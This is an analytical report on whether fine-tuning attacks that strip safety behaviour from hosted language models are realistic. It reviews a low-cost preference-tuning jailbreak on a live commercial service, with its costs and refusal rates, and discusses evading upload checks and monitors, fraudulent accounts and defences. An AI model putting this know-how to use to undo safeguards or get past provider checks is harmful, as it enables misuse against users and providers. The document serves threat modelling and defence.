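An attack can succeed in a study and still be a poor choice for anyone who wants to misuse a real service. The provider may have stopped selling the tuning method, the tuned model may have lost the ability that made it worth attacking, or the attacker may be able to get the same answers more easily elsewhere. Seven questions help to judge whether an attack is realistic.

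1. Is the access on sale, and to whom? The attacker has to be able to buy this tuning method for this base model today, or take over the account of someone who can.
2. Does the attack fit the limits on money and data? The cost should include rejected jobs and replacement accounts as well as the run that worked.
3. Did it pass a live provider's checks or only a stand-in? Passing a public moderation tool is weaker evidence, because a provider may screen uploads more strictly.
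4. Is the tuned model still capable? A model that refuses nothing but can no longer write working code is useless for hacking.
5. Is the output useful for real harm, and does it reach the attacker? Most studies count willing answers, correct or not, and few put a traffic monitor in the way.
6. Is it better than the alternatives? An attacker could also reword prompts to an ordinary hosted model or download an open-weight one.
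7. Does it survive account closure? A tuned model on a provider's servers disappears with the account, so the attacker may have to start again.

Several of these answers combine into one number. Let $d$ be the chance that the provider catches the job before release, $N$ the number of harmful requests that reach the tuned model before the account closes, $h$ the share of them that the model answers, and $u$ the share of those answers that are good enough to use. On average, one job yields

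$$U = (1-d)\cdot N \cdot h \cdot u$$

useful answers. Attack studies nearly always report $h$ and rarely report $N$ or $u$. That matters, because a model that answers 90% of harmful requests can still be nearly worthless. With $d = 0.5$, $N = 8$ and $u = 0.1$, it would take about three jobs to get one useful answer.

The questions assume somebody who wants harmful answers, so those about alternatives and bans don't apply to a careful customer whose model becomes less safe by accident. The relevant questions in that case are whether customers can buy the fine-tuning involved, whether the provider's checks would detect the loss of safety, and who can prompt the model afterwards.

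### Three published set-ups

Huang and colleagues tuned a Llama 2 7B model for 20 passes on 1,000 records. This setup does badly on most of the questions, but they designed it to measure how much of the safety data the model forgot during tuning, which is why they did the safety training themselves. As the harmful share of the tuning data rose, the model's error on the safety records rose too, and its internal representations of those records drifted further from where they had started.

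This experiment is useful evidence about why refusals disappear, but it offers little evidence about attacks on a commercial model, which has had far more safety training. It involved no live provider, and the only ability the team measured was classifying the sentiment of sentences, so the harmful answers might have been useless. The safety and harmful records also came from the same collection. A provider can use the general pattern from this work but shouldn't rely on its numbers.

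*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (Yoon, Jeung and colleagues, 2026) studies a much more realistic attack, carried out through preference tuning. The attacker has no access to weights or safety systems, only the interface that every customer uses. The paper also lists four criteria for a practical attack: the data should be harmless in content, the request should look like one from a legitimate customer, the job should need little data and money, and the tuned model should keep its other abilities.

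In April 2026, the team tested this on OpenAI's live service with ten harmless records, the fewest it accepts. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that each model answered, followed by its scores for school mathematics and following instructions. The rates before tuning were calculated from the increases the team reports.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Cost | Mathematics | Instructions |
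|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12%, 59% | $1.70 | 86%, 92% | 91%, 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7%, 70% | $1.70 | 80%, 80% | 93%, 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10%, 55% | $0.30 | 85%, 86% | 91%, 89% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 6%, 82% | $0.10 | 82%, 77% | 86%, 76% |

The models kept most of their abilities on these two tests. The team also gave them GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, but even the untuned models scored only 22% to 33%, and guessing among four options gives 25%. With starting scores that close to chance, the test can't show whether the tuned models kept the scientific knowledge a dangerous project would need.

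When the team tried an older approach from the literature on the live service, OpenAI blocked the jobs on all three GPT-4.1 models but not on GPT-4o. A test on a stand-in would have missed this. The team suspects that OpenAI had learned to recognise the pattern. An attack that worked in an earlier paper may therefore fail now, and may fail on one base model but not on another from the same company.

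Yoon and colleagues also asked five leading AI models to look for malicious intent in the ten records. Four flagged nothing, and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 8% on average. But these auditors were given each record alone and did not test the tuned models, where the damage was obvious. A jump from answering 7% of plainly worded harmful requests to answering 70% would show up in any standard safety test. OpenAI evidently released the models anyway, since the team could query them.

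The study is weakest on whether the harmful answers would be useful and whether an attacker has better alternatives to tuning. An AI judge decided whether each answer tried to further the harmful aim. It agreed with each of two human raters (about 82% and 81% of the time) more often than they agreed with each other (76%), so its verdicts are a fair measure of the model's willingness to help, but they don't measure whether the instructions would work. The team also compared tuning with ReNeLLM, an automated way of rewording prompts. Tuning often, but not always, got more answers, and an attacker who only rewords prompts doesn't leave a dataset behind. Tuning does change the model permanently, however, so the attacker can then ask plainly.

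In April this was a realistic attack on a model's willingness to answer. By December only existing, active OpenAI customers could still attempt it on OpenAI's service, and only until January 6. Google sells preference tuning of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the study didn't include Google's service. The result gives Google a reason to run the same test, but it isn't evidence of what Google would find.

The accidental version of this threat, which requires no attacker, may last longer than the deliberate one. Yoon and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B for a purpose that an ordinary customer might well have. The job achieved that purpose, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 11% to 87%.

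Learning from a misaligned teacher passes live checks but makes little sense as a route to misuse. Egler and colleagues got their number-sequence model through OpenAI's service, but they call this attack less likely because the attacker may need a misaligned teacher with the same architecture as the hosted model. If the base model is closed, the attacker would probably have to misalign a copy on the provider's service first, and would then already have the misaligned model that the second job was meant to produce. If the base model is open-weight, they could misalign the teacher on their own hardware and use it directly. The threat is more plausible when the account holder is honest, for instance a company that buys synthetic training data without knowing which model wrote it.

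| Question | Survey's test bed | Preference tuning | Misaligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access on sale? | Not with these settings at every provider | For existing OpenAI customers, until January 6 | The tuning is, the teacher isn't |
| Within limits? | Small dataset, but many passes | Yes, easily | Yes, plus the cost of the teacher |
| Passed live checks? | Not tested | Yes, in April 2026 | Yes |
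| Still capable? | Tested on one simple task | Mostly | Not established |
| Useful and not blocked? | Not measured | Willing answers, usefulness unknown | Willing answers, usefulness unknown |
| Better than alternatives? | No | Sometimes better than prompting | Not for a misuse attacker |
| Survives closure? | No account involved | Not tested | Not tested |
| Best use in a threat model | Comparing defences | Testing live services, and accidents | Checking where synthetic data came from |

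### Why not use an open-weight model?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still ask why a misuse attacker would use a hosted service when they could tune an open-weight model with no upload filter, safety test or logs.

The models available for download are now very good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

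Hosted tuning compares even less well with open-weight models than those numbers show, because Raschka uses the best closed models, which customers usually can't tune. The first closed model to match Kimi's score did so around September 1, 2026, so every public closed model that came out earlier scores lower than Kimi on his index, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker who tunes either one gets a weaker model than Kimi and is also subject to the provider's checks.

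Attackers may not need to fine-tune a model at all. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them.

The gap is wider for some kinds of harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The estimate also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained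 on. Kimi's general scores may also overstate its hacking ability, since Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026).

But a model that is months behind can still be harmful. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants such exploits doesn't need a model that is six months more advanced.

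Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much tuning could add to its capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they tuned it to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking, using web browsing for the first and security contests for the second. The tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), other open-weight models already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

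That study supports the sceptic less than it first appears to. It shows that even a leading laboratory couldn't tune an open model to outperform the best closed ones, so an attacker who needs the very best model can't make one that way. But this is less reassuring now, because the best open-weight models score above every public closed model of 2025 on Raschka's index, and worst-case tuning would start from those models.

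Hardware gives hosted services another small advantage. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as its predecessor, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 35 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, and tuning needs more memory. A fraudster can't tune a model that large on a laptop, but could run a smaller one. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models from at most a year earlier.

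So the best reply to the sceptic is that hosted models may be more capable than downloadable ones in the areas that matter. *Path to Astra* describes an OpenAI model that can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level for hacking. If a provider let customers fine-tune a model like that, an attacker who weakened its refusals could get help that no downloadable model offers. For now this is mostly a warning about future products, because customers can fine-tune only older OpenAI and Anthropic models.

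The sceptic's argument also applies only to misuse attackers. The insurer doesn't want a harmful model, so Kimi's availability doesn't protect its policyholders from a model that tuning has damaged. It doesn't prevent data poisoning either, because the person who planted the records wants to reach that particular company's users. Even if a provider decided that its base model offers misuse attackers nothing new, it would still need to test every tuned model.

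### What providers have documented

Threat reports could show whether anyone has misused a fine-tuning service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into seven areas, none of which is fine-tuning abuse: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, fraud and the illicit copying of models.

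This is weak evidence that such abuse is rare. Anthropic offers little tuning that could be abused, because customers can tune only an old Claude model, through Amazon. The areas describe the harm rather than the tool, so a fraud case involving a tuned model would probably appear under fraud. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or new, not because they were typical. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft sell tuning of more recent models, so a threat model for one of their services should draw on that company's own reports.

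Even a provider with a large tuning business could publish nothing for years while abuse went on. Suppose attackers misuse $A$ tuned models a year, the provider detects a share $c$ of them, and it describes a share $r$ of those in public. If the cases are independent, the chance of a year with no published case is about

$$e^{-A\,c\,r}$$

With 100 misused models, a detection rate of 20% and publication of one detected case in 20, the chance that no case is published is 37%. At these rates, a lack of published cases would rule out abuse with 95% confidence only on a scale of at least 300 misused models, where $A\,c\,r$ is at least 3. The lack of published cases would be much more informative if the provider reported how many tuned models it had examined and how thoroughly.

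Mass fraudulent accounts are well documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, fewer than 700 per account, to train their own models. Commercial resellers supplied the access, and one ran over 20,000 such accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three companies had responded by publication.

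The campaigns involved prompts, not tuning. Someone who only sends prompts loses almost nothing when the provider closes their account, but someone with a tuned model loses the model and has to get another job past the checks. Still, if the provider catches 56% of malicious jobs, an attacker who submits one job from each of ten accounts has a 99.7% chance of getting at least one model through. At $1.70 per job, the training would cost $17.

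A provider can also link ten accounts by the similar files they upload. Anthropic linked some of the distillation accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and it passes technical indicators to other AI companies and cloud providers. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by 90% to 99%. A misuse attacker could still succeed after a cut like that, because a fraud may take only a few dozen answers, while training a rival model takes huge numbers of them. Limiting volume therefore protects much better against copying than against misuse.

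### Who should be able to tune

Some of this evidence supports the view that no provider can secure hosted tuning against a skilled attacker. Honest and hostile customers can upload the same records, and Yoon and colleagues argue that a provider could hardly infer harmful intent from a request like theirs without also turning away legitimate customers. The UK AI Security Institute's result on the limits of per-record checks also supports this view.

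However, a provider can refuse to release a model that answers most harmful requests, whatever the customer intended. A standard test would have been enough to identify the models in Yoon and colleagues' study. The pessimists have a stronger case when a model misbehaves only under a condition the customer knows. Their case is strongest for harms that take a single answer, because closing the account afterwards would be too late to prevent them.

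Others rely on several layers of checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this "defense in depth" and lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking and monitoring, though for its frontier models in general, not fine-tuning in particular. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* describes five current practices. One of them, filtering dangerous material out of the original training data, could work unusually well against fine-tuning attacks, because ten records can undo a model's refusals but can't teach it a body of knowledge that the base model never had.

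The protection that layered checks provide depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Three checks that each miss half of all attacks would let 12.5% through if their failures were independent, and 50% if they all missed the same ones. Whether either figure is good enough depends on the harm. For example, a phishing campaign needs thousands of messages, so a provider that stops it after twenty has prevented nearly all of the damage.

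The remaining option is to sell tuning only to customers the provider has vetted. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published this month, asks governments to expand "Know Your Customer" rules, like those that banks follow. Providers would identify who gets elevated access to high-risk capabilities and who ultimately controls that access, then watch for signs of compromise or evasion. For tuning, these checks would make a replacement account much harder to get, since the attacker would need a convincing company and not just another email address. The provider could also compare the customer's stated purpose with the records.

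Vetting can shut out small firms and independent researchers, including those who find security flaws. Attackers can also target the vetting, and Anthropic reports that fraudulent accounts most often came in through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. A customer with a clean record can still upload poisoned data, weaken a model by accident or lose its password.

These positions conflict less once we consider how capable the base model is. If a hosted model is no better than what anyone can download, vetting does little to reduce misuse, and a provider can reasonably sell fine-tuning to the public with a good test before release. If the hosted model is clearly better at something dangerous, the provider has a much stronger case for vetting customers and monitoring their traffic. Outside customers should probably not be able to tune a model that could help someone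 cause a catastrophe with a single answer until the checks improve a great deal.

### One claimed attack at two services

Suppose a paper claims that for $40 a customer can tune a certain hosted model to help with fraud, but only when a condition known to the customer is met. Under that condition, the model answers 30% of harmful requests. In a standard safety test, it answers 1%, the same as the base model. The tuned model keeps its other abilities, and half of its harmful answers are usable.

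Two hypothetical companies sell fine-tuning of this model. The self-serve company accepts anyone with a payment card and logs everything. An AI agent reads each uploaded file and tests the tuned model under conditions found in the file, which catches half of malicious jobs. For jobs that get through, a monitor blocks half of the harmful requests, and the company closes the account after the third blocked request.

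The enterprise company sells only to businesses it has vetted. Its contracts forbid staff and software from inspecting customers' records or conversations. It may test a tuned model, but only with its own questions.

| Question | Self-serve, full logging | Enterprise, may not read customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Access on sale? | To anyone | To vetted businesses; others need a stolen account or a job there |
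| Within limits? | Yes, but every failure costs $40 and an account | Yes, and the victim pays |
| Passes the live checks? | Half the time | Yes, because the standard test looks normal |
| Still capable? | Yes | Yes |
| Useful and not blocked? | Half of the requests get through, until the account closes | Yes, nothing looks at the traffic |
| Better than alternatives? | No, an open-weight model gives more for less | Only for someone who wants the victim's name and bill |
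| Survives closure? | No, three blocked requests end it | Until the victim notices |
| Verdict | Possible for a stranger, but hardly worth it | Unrealistic for a stranger, serious from a thief or a rogue employee |

At the self-serve company, an average of three harmful requests get through before the third blocked one. Each job therefore yields $0.5 \times 3 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.225$ useful answers, so one useful answer costs about $178 in training fees and uses up four or five accounts. At the enterprise company, a thief who sends 20 harmful requests a day for 30 days without being noticed gets $600 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 90$ useful answers from a single job.

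The two companies should therefore prepare for different attackers. The self-serve company mainly has to guard against one person using many accounts, so it gains most from matching files and payment details across accounts. The enterprise company should invest in login security and give customers a monitor they can run themselves, since a business whose account has been stolen wants to remove the thief. Its privacy terms are less of a handicap against other attacks. For example, if a model gave harmful answers in ordinary conversation, as Yoon and colleagues' models did, the enterprise company could catch it before release without reading the customer's data.
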